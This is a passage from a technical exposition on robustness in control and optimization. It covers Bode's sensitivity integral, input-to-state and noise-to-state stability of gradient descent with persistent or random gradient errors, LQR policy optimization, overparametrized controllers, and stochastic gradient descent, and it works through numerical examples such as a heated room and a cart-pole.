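The room is an exception because its L = K/(s + 0.1) falls off only like 1/ω, so the integral is −πK/2, or −0.63 for K = 0.4. X. Chen notes in *principles of feedback design* that practical mechanical systems usually fall off faster, since a motor, for example, takes a force as input and produces a position.

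The theorem also applies to the room with a more realistic heater, which takes time to warm up. Suppose its output approaches the commanded level at a rate of 2 per hour. With K = 0.4, a constant draught of 1 °C per hour still causes an error of 2 °C, but the heating now amplifies disturbances with periods shorter than about 8 hours, by up to 11%. With K = 4, the steady error falls to 0.24 °C, but a disturbance with a period of 2 hours has 1.7 times the effect it would have without heating. This happens because the draught has changed direction by the time the heat arrives, so the heater adds to the disturbance instead of opposing it.

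*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the integral to how much faster the system becomes when the loop is closed. Without the heater's lag, feedback raises the room's decay rate from 0.1 to 0.5, and the integral is −π/2 times this increase. With the lag, the room and heater have decay rates of 0.1 and 2 without feedback. Feedback can redistribute these rates, but their sum stays at 2.1, so the integral is zero. If the system diverges without feedback, the integral equals π times the sum of the rates at which it diverges, so amplification must outweigh reduction.

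The theorem does not specify which frequencies are amplified. A designer who knows that the weather varies mostly over days can accept worse performance at periods of an hour or two, where the room's heat capacity already limits the error. Integral action, which adds up past errors, can remove the effect of a constant draught entirely, but a controller that uses it must still perform worse at other frequencies. The best regulator therefore depends on which disturbances occur, and a single worst-case gain does not include that information.

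## Gradient descent with persistent errors in the gradient

Gradient descent minimizes a cost J(z) by moving the parameters z downhill, against the gradient ∇J. The target is the minimizer, and the disturbance is the difference between the true gradient and the one the algorithm uses. An engineer who tunes a machine by experiment has to estimate the gradient from noisy measurements. Rounding, crude simulations and small data sets cause errors too, and these errors don't stop when the parameters get close to the minimizer. If the algorithm uses ∇J − d instead of ∇J, the continuous-time version, *gradient flow*, is

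z' = −∇J(z) + d.

### The cost as a Lyapunov function

Gradient flow comes with an obvious candidate for a Lyapunov function, the excess cost h = J(z) − J*, where J* is the minimum. By the chain rule, h' = −|∇J|² + ∇J · d. Young's inequality bounds the last term by half of |∇J|² plus half of |d|², so

h' ≤ −½|∇J|² + ½|d|².

The excess cost therefore falls wherever the slope |∇J| is larger than the gradient error. This is almost an ISS-Lyapunov inequality, but the dissipation depends on the slope and not on h. To close the gap we need a *gradient-dominance condition*,

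|∇J(z)| ≥ α(h),

which rules out places where the cost is high but nearly flat. It gives h' ≤ −½α(h)² + ½|d|².

The excess cost must also be a size function, meaning it must grow without limit as x goes to infinity or approaches the edge of the permitted region. Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, gives the example J = e^(−x). The magnitude of its slope equals its excess cost everywhere, so it satisfies gradient dominance with α(h) = h, but it has no minimizer, and gradient descent increases x forever.

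### How steep the cost is far from the minimum

The guarantee depends on how α behaves when h is large. *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* sets out three cases for gradient flow, and Cui and colleagues prove the discrete-time counterparts.

| Lower bound α on the slope | Example of a cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing and unbounded | z⁴/4 | ISS |
| Increasing but bounded | (1 + k²)/(2k), for k > 0 | Small-disturbance ISS |
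| Positive for h > 0, but may fade | ln(1 + z²) | Integral ISS |

If α is unbounded, then for any disturbance of size at most D, the excess cost falls whenever it is above α⁻¹(D), so α⁻¹(D) is an ultimate bound. If α levels off, this bound holds only when D is below α's upper limit. If α fades, we can still integrate the inequality to get h(t) ≤ h(0) + ½∫|d|² ds. Gradient errors with a finite squared integral therefore cannot drive the cost to infinity, but small persistent errors can. This happens in the update with the fading correction, which is gradient descent on the third cost in the table.

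The best-known gradient-dominance condition is the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, |∇J|² ≥ 2μh for some μ > 0. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (2016) credits Polyak with proving in 1963 that gradient descent converges exponentially under this condition. The cost need not be convex, but every point where the gradient vanishes must be a global minimum. With gradient errors, h' ≤ −μh + ½D², so the lasting excess cost is at most D²/(2μ). The cost μz²/2 reaches this bound under a constant error.

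Fast convergence near the minimum does not imply resistance to large errors, or vice versa. Convergence is eventually exponential if α(h) is at least a constant multiple of √h for small h, whereas the three guarantees depend on α at large h. The function ln(1 + z²) meets the condition for exponential convergence but has the weakest guarantee. The function z⁴/4 has the strongest guarantee because its slope grows without limit far from zero, but its slope near zero is too small for exponential convergence. *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems* (2025) covers random gradient noise, which needs its own definitions.

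### Choosing the step size

An actual algorithm moves in steps,

z(n+1) = z(n) − η(∇J(z(n)) − d(n)),

and a step that is too long can overshoot the minimum. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then the cost after a step is at most its straight-line prediction plus L/2 times the squared length of the step. Writing g for ∇J(z(n)) and d for d(n), we get

h(n+1) ≤ h(n) − ηg · (g − d) + (Lη²/2)|g − d|².

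If η ≤ 1/L, the last term is at most (η/2)|g − d|². When we expand the squares, the products g · d cancel, leaving

h(n+1) ≤ h(n) − (η/2)(|g|² − |d|²).

This is the continuous-time inequality multiplied by the step size.

Many costs have no single L that works everywhere. Cui and colleagues therefore use a value that is valid wherever the cost is no higher than it is now, and require η to stay between some fixed positive minimum and 1/L. They show that when |d| is at most ½α(h), the next point stays in that region. Provided that D is less than half the ceiling of α, the guaranteed neighbourhood is

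h ≤ α⁻¹(2D).

The factor of 2 is a safety margin in the proof. For z⁴/4 the slope is |z|³, so with gradient errors of up to 0.004 the guaranteed neighbourhood is |z|³ ≤ 0.008, or |z| ≤ 0.2. A constant error of 0.004 leaves z at 0.159, where the slope cancels the error. In continuous time this is also the worst case, because the gradient flow is the cubic system x' = −x³ + d. The guaranteed bound is therefore about a quarter larger than the worst case in |z|, and about 2.5 times the worst case in the objective z⁴/4.

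The same cost function shows why the step size has to adapt. Its curvature is 3z², so the largest allowed step size is 1/3 at z = 1 and 1/300 at z = 10. With a fixed step size of 1/3, the iteration would go from z = 10 to −323 and then diverge, even with an exact gradient. Near the minimum, at z = 0.001, the limit 1/(3z²) allows a step size of 333,000, and a gradient error of 0.004 would then move z by more than 1,300. The step size therefore also needs a fixed upper limit. If that limit is 1/3, the bound of 0.2 holds.

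### Tuning a regulator by gradient descent

The second cost in the table comes from a small control problem. Let x' = u, with x(0) = 1 and feedback u = −kx. The state decays as e^(−kt), and the accumulated cost of deviation and control effort, ∫(x² + u²) dt, is

J(k) = (1 + k²)/(2k).

A low k lets the deviation last too long, and a high k uses too much effort. The optimum is k = 1, where the objective equals 1. Only positive values of k are allowed, because otherwise x does not return to zero.

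The slope is ½(1 − 1/k²). It is unbounded near k = 0, but for large k it approaches ½ even though the cost keeps rising. Sontag proves that |J'| ≥ √(h/(1 + 4h)). This bound approaches ½ as h grows, and no lower bound in terms of h can have a higher limit. Substituting h = (k − 1)²/(2k) reduces the inequality to k(k − 1)² + 2 ≥ 0, which holds for all k > 0.

Suppose the gradient error adds a constant d > 0 to the flow, so that k' = −½(1 − 1/k²) + d. For d < 1/2, k settles at 1/√(1 − 2d), where the cost is (1 − d)/√(1 − 2d). At d = 0.3 this gives k ≈ 1.58 and a cost of about 1.107. At d = 0.49, k is about 7.1 and the cost is about 3.6. At d = 0.6 there is no equilibrium, and k grows by at least 0.1 per unit of time, so the cost rises without limit even though the controller never becomes unstable.

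For D = 0.3, Sontag's bound of D²/(1 − 4D²) gives an excess of at most 0.141, compared with the true 0.107. Because of its factor of 2, the discrete-time theorem covers only errors below 0.25 and does not apply at 0.3, although gradient descent with small steps would settle at the same k. In continuous time, errors that push k towards smaller values raise the cost far less. With an error of −0.6, k settles at 0.67 and the cost at 1.08, because the slope steepens without limit as k approaches 0 and can therefore balance an error of any size.

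The bound on the slope also makes the undisturbed flow slow. From k = 100, it takes nearly 200 units of time to reach k = 2, and the cost falls by about ¼ per unit. The decrease becomes exponential only near the optimum.

Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, can have the same weakness. Sontag fits one parameter to two data points and gets a loss function whose slope tends to 1 on one side and −2 on the other. A constant disturbance between −2 and 1 shifts the fitted parameter, but one outside this range makes it diverge.

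### Linear-quadratic regulators in general

The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) problem extends this example to systems x' = Ax + Bu with several states and inputs. The feedback is u = −Kx, and the cost is the integral of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, averaged over starting states, where the matrices Q and R weight deviation and effort. If A and B are known, solving a matrix equation gives the optimal K. Another method is gradient descent directly on K, which *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* traces to work by Levine and Athans in 1970. This method, now called *policy optimization*, has become a test case for reinforcement learning because it still works when A and B are unknown and the gradient has to come from experiments.

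The right form of gradient dominance for this problem took a few attempts to find. *Convergence and sample complexity of gradient methods* (2019) proved exponential convergence from every stabilizing K, but at a rate that depends on the initial K. Such estimates yield only integral ISS. Sontag's *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021) applied ISS to the problem but wrongly stated that α was unbounded. Cui, Jiang and Sontag's *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows* (2023) corrected this with a one-dimensional counterexample much like the one above. It also proved that a bounded, increasing α always exists in continuous time, so the flow is both small-disturbance ISS and integral ISS.

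The ceiling follows from the form of the gradient, 2(RK − BᵀP)Y. The matrix P gives the cost from each starting state, and Y measures how much the state accumulates before it dies out. In the proof, the bound on the first factor grows in proportion to the distance from the optimum and the bound on Y shrinks in inverse proportion, so their product stays bounded. Y is small for a very strong controller because it removes deviations almost at once. *Revisiting Strong Duality, Hidden Convexity, and Gradient Dominance* (2025) confirms that the classical condition does not hold globally in continuous time, even under strong assumptions about the system.

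*Natural gradient descent* removes the factor Y. In the small example, the flow becomes k' = −(k − 1/k) + d, and an error of d = 0.6 now leaves k at 1.34 instead of sending it to infinity. This holds only if the error enters after Y has been removed. If the error is already in the ordinary gradient, removing Y multiplies the error by 2k too. The error term becomes 1.2k, which exceeds the correction k − 1/k, so k grows exponentially. Cui and colleagues prove small-disturbance ISS for natural gradient descent and the related Gauss–Newton method, in both cases with the error added to the final update direction.

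#### When the system itself moves in steps

For systems that move in discrete time, the LQR cost satisfies the classical Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition globally. *LQR through the Lens of First Order Methods* (2019) derives gradient descent's exponential convergence from this kind of gradient dominance. *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* explains the contrast by approximating x' = u with steps of length τ. The state is then multiplied by 1 − τk at each step, and the cost becomes

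(1 + k²)/(k(2 − τk)), for 0 < k < 2/τ.

A gain above 2/τ overcorrects so much that the state diverges. The cost and the magnitude of its slope therefore grow without bound as the gain approaches either end of the permitted range.

With a sampling period of τ = 0.1, the gradient error of 0.6 that made k diverge in continuous time instead leaves k at 2.7, with a cost of 1.77 against an optimum of 1.05. With τ = 0.01, k settles at 17.7 and the cost at 9.7. The constant in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition tends to zero with τ, so for finely sampled systems the discrete-time guarantee is only slightly stronger than the continuous-time one.

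#### A simulated cart and pole

Cui and colleagues simulated the tuning of a controller that balances a 0.1 kg pendulum on a 1 kg cart, using a linear model with four states. They started from a stabilizing K and used a step size of 0.01. They added σ times a sum of 100 sine waves with random frequencies to each entry of the update direction, so the error in each entry was typically about 7σ. They ran the standard method for up to 20,000 iterations, and the natural gradient and Gauss–Newton methods for up to 2,000.

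At σ = 1, the standard method came close to the optimal K after about 15,000 iterations and stayed near it. The other two methods did so after about 500. At σ = 20, all three runs ended early because K no longer stabilized the cart and pole. This fits the theorems, but the experiment tested only two noise levels from one starting point, so it shows only that the threshold for this kind of noise lies somewhere between those levels. The noise also changed sign constantly, so a steady error of the same size could well do more harm.

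### When the cost misses a direction

K can lose stability even without any gradient error. The LQR results assume that the average covers starting states in every direction, so that the cost becomes infinite as K approaches the edge of the stabilizing set. *Boundary Collisions and Weak Excitation in LQR Policy-Gradient Flows* (Liu, 2026) drops this assumption. In its example with two state variables, the cost counts only deviations that start in the first variable. From an open set of stabilizing gains, the exact gradient flow then reaches the edge of stability in finite time, and the cost decreases throughout.

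The cost can stay finite even as y, the rate at which the dangerous motion dies out, goes to zero. That motion adds a term to the cost proportional to a²/y, where a measures how strongly the chosen starting states excite it. If a stayed fixed, this term would grow without bound, but along Liu's trajectories a shrinks in proportion to y, so the term goes to zero.

Adding the missing starting states with a small weight ε restores the barrier. Liu proves that the smallest y along the way is then of order √ε. A rough calculation explains the square root. The added states contribute a cost of order ε/y, with slope of order ε/y², which can balance the steady slope of the remaining cost only when y is about √ε. Doubling the safety margin therefore takes four times the weight. A designer who gives the missing states very little weight may satisfy the theorem and still pass close to instability.

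### Controllers with more parameters than they need

A neural network with linear layers represents the controller as a product of several matrices, even when one is enough, so the controller is *overparametrized*. *Convergence Analysis of Overparametrized LQR Formulations* (de Oliveira, Siami and Sontag, 2024) gives a conservation law for the gradient flow of this controller and uses it to prove that solutions stay bounded and converge to points where the gradient vanishes.

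The simplest case replaces k with a product k₁k₂. The flow becomes

k₁' = −J'(k)k₂, k₂' = −J'(k)k₁.

Since k₁² and k₂² change at the same rate, their difference never changes. Its absolute value c is the *imbalance*. The product itself obeys

k' = −(k₁² + k₂²)J'(k), with k₁² + k₂² = √(c² + 4k²).

The descent on k is thus the same as before, but faster by a factor that increases with c. *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* states as a theorem that, with one state and one input, if two flows start at the same cost, the one with the larger imbalance has the lower cost at every later time. Larger imbalance also sped up convergence in a simulation with five states, three inputs and ten hidden units.

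The factor is at least 2k, which compensates for the slope levelling off as k grows. For the cost (1 + k²)/(2k), the flow with c = 0 takes about 4 units of time to go from k = 100 to k = 2, instead of nearly 200. This flow is identical to the natural gradient flow. *On the (almost) Global Exponential Convergence of the Overparameterized Policy Optimization* (Wafi, de Oliveira and Sontag, 2025) studies when such a reformulation makes convergence exponential.

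Some of this speedup only rescales time. Near the optimum, the curvature rises by the same factor k₁² + k₂², so the largest stable step size shrinks by that factor and the number of steps need not fall.

The gain in robustness is more substantial. Gradient errors of total size D in k₁ and k₂ can push k at a speed of at most D√(k₁² + k₂²), while the correction is (k₁² + k₂²)|J'|. At large k the correction is always larger, so no bounded error can drive this k to infinity. However, a small constant error in k₁ still moves the pair slowly along the curve k₁k₂ = 1, where the cost is constant but the imbalance between the two factors keeps growing. With a fixed step size, the growing curvature would eventually make the algorithm unstable.

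Similar analyses now cover other problems. *On the Convergence of Overparameterized Problems* (de Oliveira, Jatkar and Sontag, 2026) extends the convergence results to any analytic cost that is a size function. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) proves gradient dominance for a network with a nonlinear activation, as long as the controller keeps a margin of stability.

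### Saddles and several minima

Overparametrization can also create points where the gradient vanishes although the cost is not minimal. For example, the system x' = −x + u is stable even without control, so k = 0 is permitted. The cost is 0.5 at k = 0 and 0.414 at the optimum, yet both components of the gradient are zero at k₁ = k₂ = 0. Any α would therefore have to be zero at an excess cost of 0.086, so no gradient-dominance condition can hold everywhere.

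This point is a saddle, and near it the sum s = k₁ + k₂ obeys s' ≈ s/2 + d₁ + d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the gradient errors. Without errors, only starts with s = 0 converge to the saddle, but a start with s at one millionth takes about 28 units of time to move well away. A total gradient error of 0.01 that always opposes the motion can hold any state with |s| up to 0.02 near the saddle indefinitely. *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* guarantees that, for starts off the line s = 0, the lasting excess can be made arbitrarily small by keeping the gradient errors small enough. The permitted error must shrink as the start approaches the line.

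A second minimum is a harder problem, because it attracts an open set of starting points. The cost x⁴/4 − x²/2 + 0.2x has its global minimum near −1.09 and a worse one near 0.88. With exact gradients, every start above 0.21 ends at the worse minimum, with an excess cost of 0.40. Local ISS holds around each minimum. *From Cursed to Competitive* (2026) uses local ISS to study algorithms that estimate gradients from cost values alone. It bounds the distance to the nearby minimum, whether or not that minimum is global.

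A gradient error can even help here. Between the worse minimum and the top of the barrier at 0.21, the slope of the cost never exceeds 0.185 in magnitude, so a constant push of −0.19 moves the state out of the worse basin and into the better one. If the push then stops, the state converges to the global minimum, which it would not have reached with exact gradients.

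## Bounded worst-case disturbances and random noise

The guarantees for gradient descent cover every error up to a given size, including a constant error in the most harmful direction. Errors from random sampling usually vary in direction and partly cancel, but there may be no limit on how large each one can be. ISS doesn't account for this cancellation and requires a limit on error size, so control theorists use a separate notion for random noise.

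### Why ISS does not cover white noise

*White noise* is the standard model of rapid random disturbance. Over a time h, it adds a normally distributed amount to the state, with mean zero and standard deviation σ√h, independent of all earlier additions. The constant σ is the noise *intensity*. With σ = 1 °C per square root of an hour, noise alone would typically move the room's temperature by 1 °C in an hour and by 0.13 °C in a minute. These changes correspond to rates of 1 and 7.7 °C per hour, and over one second the typical rate is 60 °C per hour. The rate grows without limit as the interval shrinks, so ‖d‖ is infinite, and so is the ISS bound on the error.

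Mateos-Núñez and Cortés (2015) point out in *pth moment noise-to-state stability of stochastic differential equations with persistent noise* that white noise is not a valid input in ISS theory. The integral of an ISS input has finite total variation over any finite time, while the integral of white noise has infinite total variation over any interval, however short.

### Noise-to-state stability

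Deng, Krstic and Williams (2001), in *Stabilization of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Driven by Noise of Unknown Covariance*, replaced the size of the noise with its intensity. They considered systems of the form

dx = f(x) dt + g(x)Σ(t) dB,

where B is accumulated white noise of intensity 1 and the matrix Σ(t) scales it. The size of the covariance, ‖ΣΣᵀ‖, measures how much variance the noise adds per unit of time. For the room, it is σ².

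A system is *noise-to-state stable* (NSS) if, for every permitted failure probability ε between 0 and 1, there are a class KL function β and a class K function γ such that

P{ |x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(S) } ≥ 1 − ε

for every starting state and every time t, where S is the largest value of ‖ΣΣᵀ‖. The functions may depend on ε. The covariance can be unknown and vary over time, so the definition still contains a worst case, but over intensities and not over individual kicks. Deng and colleagues also treat control design as a game in which the opponent picks the covariance.

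Their own result bounds the average of a Lyapunov function. *Markov's inequality* turns this into a probability bound, since a non-negative quantity exceeds r times its average with probability at most 1/r. Mateos-Núñez and Cortés similarly define a version that bounds the average of |x|^p.

The Lyapunov test uses V's expected rate of change,

LV = ∇V · f + ½ tr(Σᵀgᵀ∇²V gΣ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and ∇²V contains V's second derivatives. A deterministic disturbance acts through V's slope. Random kicks are as likely to go up the slope as down it, so to first order they cancel on average. But V is shaped like a bowl, and where it curves upwards a step uphill raises V by more than an equal step downhill lowers it. The second term is this average rise. If V is smooth and unbounded at infinity, and LV ≤ −α(|x|) + γ(‖ΣΣᵀ‖) with α of class K-infinity, the system is NSS.

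### The room under random noise

For the room with V = x², LV = −2kx² + σ². Taking averages gives a linear equation for the mean-square error, with the solution

E[x²] = e^(−2kt)x(0)² + (σ²/2k)(1 − e^(−2kt)).

The steady-state standard deviation is therefore σ/√(2k). The table compares it with the worst case for D = 1 °C per hour and σ = 1 °C per square root of an hour.

| Correction strength k (per hour) | Worst-case error D/k | Standard deviation σ/√(2k) |
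|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 °C | 1 °C |
| 2 | 0.5 °C | 0.5 °C |

Making the correction four times as strong divides the worst-case error by four but the random error only by two. The room in effect remembers the last 1/k hours of disturbance. Pushes in the same direction add up in proportion to that time, whereas the typical sum of independent kicks grows only like its square root. A designer who assumes the wrong model will therefore misjudge what a stronger heater is worth. (The two errors are equal at k = 2 only because of the chosen D and σ, which have different units.)

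One could make white noise fit the ISS framework by taking hourly readings and cutting off the noise at five standard deviations. At k = 0.5, the net effect of an hour's noise has a standard deviation of 0.80 °C, so the cut-off is 4.0 °C and the ISS bound is a deviation of 4.0/(1 − 0.607), or about 10 °C, from the room's setting. But the room is within 2 °C of its setting 95% of the time. It would reach a 10 °C deviation only if the noise were at the five-standard-deviation cut-off, in the same direction, for many hours in a row.

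The NSS radius depends on ε. At k = 0.5, the room's error is normally distributed, so it is below 1.96 °C with probability 95% and below 3.3 °C with probability 99.9%. A proof that uses only the mean-square error has to rely on Markov's inequality, which gives 4.5 °C and 32 °C for the same probabilities. Fang and Gao (2016) state the Markov bound for general systems in *Time Average Analysis for Exponential Noise-to-State Stability System* and object that it does not rule out extreme events.

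### One moment or the whole path

In the NSS definition, "for every time t" is outside the probability, so the bound applies to each time separately, and the chance of having exceeded it at least once grows over time. At k = 0.5, a room that starts on target has at least a 95% probability of being within 2 °C of its setting at any given time, but on average it first leaves that range after about nine hours.

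Under unbounded noise, no finite bound on the state holds for all time, so *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) bounds the state over a finite number of steps K. With probability at least 1 − ε, the bound must hold at every step up to K, and the gains may depend on both K and ε. The proof rescales and shifts the Lyapunov function into a non-negative quantity whose average never rises. *Ville's inequality*, a version of Markov's inequality for entire paths, then limits the probability that this quantity ever exceeds a given level.

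For the room, splitting the allowed failure probability evenly among the readings gives a usable bound. All 8,760 hourly readings in a year stay within the radius with probability at least 95% if each one falls outside it with probability at most 0.05/8,760. For normally distributed errors, the radius is then about 4.5 °C, compared with 1.96 °C for a single reading. Markov's inequality alone gives 419 °C, so the shape of the noise distribution matters far more here than for a single reading.

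Fang and Gao instead bound the share of time that a single trajectory spends near the target. They prove that for almost every trajectory, the long-run share of time within a radius r has a lower bound that tends to 1 as r grows, even if the noise does not directly affect every state variable. The room is more than 2 °C from its setting for an average of about 65 minutes a day. This average helps in estimating discomfort, but not in deciding whether a pipe will ever freeze.

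### Stochastic gradient descent

*Stochastic gradient descent* estimates each gradient from a random sample of the data. For the cost z²/2, with step size η and independent errors d(n) of mean 0 and variance 1, the update is

z(n+1) = (1 − η)z(n) + ηd(n).

With random errors, each step multiplies the variance v of z by (1 − η)² and adds η². Setting v = (1 − η)²v + η² gives a steady-state variance of η/(2 − η). The standard deviation is 0.23 at η = 0.1 and 0.07 at η = 0.01. Smaller steps reduce it because z averages over more samples. An adversary who can choose any error of size up to 1 can hold z at 1 for either step size by setting d = 1 at every step. Smaller steps shrink the correction and the error equally, so the equilibrium stays at 1.

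The continuous-time approximation gives a variance of η/2, which is accurate for small steps but is half the true value at η = 1 and a twentieth of it at η = 1.9. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives exact distributions for quadratic costs with several parameters and also finds much larger fluctuations than the continuous theory predicts.

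Sampling noise may also grow with distance from the minimizer. *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) covers costs whose curvature lies between μ > 0 and L, with a noise variance of at most σ₀² + σ₁²|e|² at distance |e| from the minimizer. Each step multiplies the mean-square error by at most 1 − 2μη + η²(L² + σ₁²) and adds at most η²σ₀². The lasting mean-square error is therefore at most

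ησ₀²/(2μ − η(L² + σ₁²)),

provided that the denominator is positive. For z²/2 with constant unit noise, this is exactly η/(2 − η). With μ = L = 1 and σ₁ = 3, the guarantee requires η < 0.2 instead of η < 2.

#### Decreasing steps

If the step size shrinks over time, the effect of random errors can vanish. With η = 1/(n + 1) at step n, z becomes the average of all the errors, and its standard deviation after n steps is 1/√n, or 0.01 after 10,000 steps. In general, the step sizes should have an infinite sum, so that the algorithm can still travel any distance, and their squares should have a finite sum, so that the accumulated noise stays finite. The noise must also have mean zero given everything that came before. *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2026) uses conditions of this type, named after Robbins and Monro, to relate the algorithm's long-run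 behaviour to gradient flow. Decreasing steps do not reduce the effect of a constant error of 1, because its average is still 1.

However, decreasing steps make z adapt slowly. Suppose that the minimizer jumps from 0 to 1 after 10,000 steps. Because z is the average of all samples so far, it takes another 10,000 steps to cover half the distance. With a constant step size, it takes 7 steps if the size is 0.1 and 69 if it is 0.01.

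Averaging the iterates leads to the same trade-off. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses an exponential moving average, which keeps a fraction b of the old average at each step and adds 1 − b times the new iterate. With η = 0.1 and b = 0.99, the paper's formula gives the average a standard deviation of 0.068, about the same as plain descent with η = 0.01. The average is also about as slow as plain descent with that η, taking 79 steps to cover half the distance after the jump.

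Hu and colleagues also prove that averaging can leave some error. If the cost is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other, the average of the iterates can converge to a point other than the minimum, even when the noise has zero mean. In an experiment with a 675-million-parameter image generator, combining averaging with shrinking steps gave the most stable parameters but slowed further improvement. This is a reason to tolerate some permanent noise when the target is expected to change.

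### Small-covariance noise-to-state stability

A correction that levels off may cope with weak noise but not with strong noise. For such cases, Cui, Jiang and Sontag's *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems* defines a property weaker than NSS. It requires the NSS bound from every starting state, but only when ‖ΣΣᵀ‖ stays below some fixed limit. The paper describes trajectories that enter a neighbourhood and remain there with high probability, but its definition and theorem apply to each time separately, as in ordinary NSS.

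The test is

LV ≤ −α(V) + γ(‖ΣΣᵀ‖).

If α is increasing, the system is NSS when α is unbounded and satisfies the small-covariance version when α is bounded. If α is merely positive away from the target, the system is *integral NSS*, which bounds the error by a decaying term plus the accumulated noise intensity.

For gradient flow with noise, the excess cost h serves as V, and

Lh = −|∇J|² + ½ tr(Σᵀ∇²J Σ).

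With n parameters and curvature at most L, the second term is at most ½nL‖ΣΣᵀ‖. Gradient dominance, |∇J| ≥ α(h), bounds the first. The three cases are then the same as for worst-case errors, with noise intensity in place of error size. The paper proves the same results for gradient descent with momentum.

Where the curvature is unbounded, as in the LQR problem, the paper multiplies the correction by a speed η(h) that depends on the excess cost h. Its LQR theorem gives NSS if η(h) grows faster than h³, and the small-covariance property if it grows in proportion to h³. Speeding up works here because the noise in the model acts directly on the parameters and does not grow with η. If the noise is in the gradient estimate instead, the correction's effect on the cost grows like η but the noise term like η², so speeding up far from the optimum could do harm.

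#### Logistic regression

The paper's second application is logistic regression, assuming that the data vary in every direction of the parameter space and that no linear rule separates the two outcomes perfectly. With perfect separation, the loss would have no minimizer, like the cost e^(−x). Under these assumptions, the loss is strictly convex with bounded curvature, and its slope along every ray from the minimizer rises towards a positive limit. Taking the smallest slope over all directions at each excess loss gives an increasing α, which is bounded because the gradient is bounded. Logistic regression therefore has the small-covariance property.

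The limit on the covariance can come from the test rather than the system. Under noise of constant intensity σ in each parameter, gradient flow has a stationary density proportional to e^(−2J/σ²), if this function has a finite integral. In the earlier example with two data points, the logistic loss grows linearly on both sides, so the integral is finite for every σ. No intensity makes this system diverge, although a constant error outside the range from −2 to 1 does. The one-parameter regulator with cost (1 + k²)/(2k) behaves similarly. A constant gradient error of 0.6 drives k to infinity, but under white noise of intensity 2 the cost settles at an average of about 2.6.

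#### A correction that fades

The contrast is even greater for the cost ln(1 + z²), whose slope fades with distance. However weak a constant push is, it can carry off states that start far enough away. Under white noise, V = z² gives

LV = −4z²/(1 + z²) + σ²,

which is negative at large z if σ < 2. A stationary distribution exists for every such σ, whatever the starting state. At σ = 2 or above there is none, and the spread keeps growing. The system therefore has a true limit on the noise intensity.

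It also shows how fast the radius can grow as ε falls. For large t, the paper's theorem bounds V by (2/ε)α⁻¹(cγ(‖ΣΣᵀ‖)), where c is slightly above 1. For the room, this gives a valid but larger than necessary radius of 6.3 °C at ε = 0.05, and ten times that at ε = 0.0005. For the fading correction, the formula gives too small a radius. At σ² = 2, the stationary density is proportional to 1/(1 + z²), so |z| exceeds 64 about 1% of the time, but with α(V) = 4V/(1 + V) and c = 1.1, the formula gives a radius of only 16 at ε = 0.01.

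The error is in a step of the proof that divides time into successive excursions outside a level set. When the state touches the boundary, white noise immediately makes it cross infinitely often, so there is no next excursion to count. A finite radius still exists for every ε in this example, but it grows like 1/ε instead of 1/√ε.

### Choosing a model of the environment

The worst-case model suits an environment that can respond to the system. A competitor, or a hacker who corrupts training data, can choose errors that all push in the same direction, and then a small noise variance offers no protection. A miscalibrated sensor or an unrepresentative data set can introduce a fixed bias that is just as persistent. The bound for gradient descent by Cui and colleagues covers both cases if the errors are small enough.

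Many natural disturbances lie between the two models because they are random but correlated over time. Suppose that the room's disturbance has standard deviation s and that its correlation fades at rate a, like e^(−at). The temperature's lasting variance is then

s²/(k(k + a)).

If the disturbance changes slowly, a is much smaller than k and the standard deviation is close to s/k, which has the same form as the worst case. If it changes quickly, the variance is close to s²/(ka), and the standard deviation falls only as 1/√k. With weather that lasts about ten hours (a = 0.1), raising k from 0.5 to 2 cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 3.7. With gusts that last about six minutes (a = 10), the factor is 2.1. Treating the weather as white noise would therefore underestimate how much the stronger heater helps. The theorem of Culbertson and colleagues assumes independent disturbances, so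 it does not apply directly to correlated ones. One remedy is to model the weather as a state variable driven by independent noise.

Noise can also have such heavy tails that its variance is infinite, and the NSS bound then doesn't apply because it needs a finite covariance. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) cites an analysis by Dang and colleagues that models gradient noise this way, as a process with occasional large jumps. Changing the algorithm may help more than changing the model. *Normalized* gradient descent fixes the length of each step and uses the gradient only for direction. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) studies a version with momentum. On z²/2 with η = 0.1, a single gradient error of 1,000 moves ordinary gradient descent by 100 but normalized gradient descent by only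 0.1. Steps toward the minimum are also limited to 0.1, so normalized gradient descent needs about 10,000 steps to reach it from z = 1,000.

When average performance matters, as with heating bills, a worst-case bound may lead to an expensive design that guards against sequences of events that almost never occur. For a two-legged robot on uneven ground, a good average is not enough because a single fall ends the walk. Culbertson and colleagues simulated such a robot with random step heights, most of them small. Their bound on the probability of leaving the safe region over a finite number of steps was conservative, but it gave useful guarantees for a wider range of step heights than the worst-case ISS bound did.

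## Moving targets and predictable disturbances

The best settings for a power grid change with sunshine and demand, and the best spam filter changes as spammers adapt. An algorithm that follows such an optimum has a lasting error even if its gradients are exact. ISS theory covers this error if we treat the speed of the optimum as the disturbance.

### Lag behind a moving minimum

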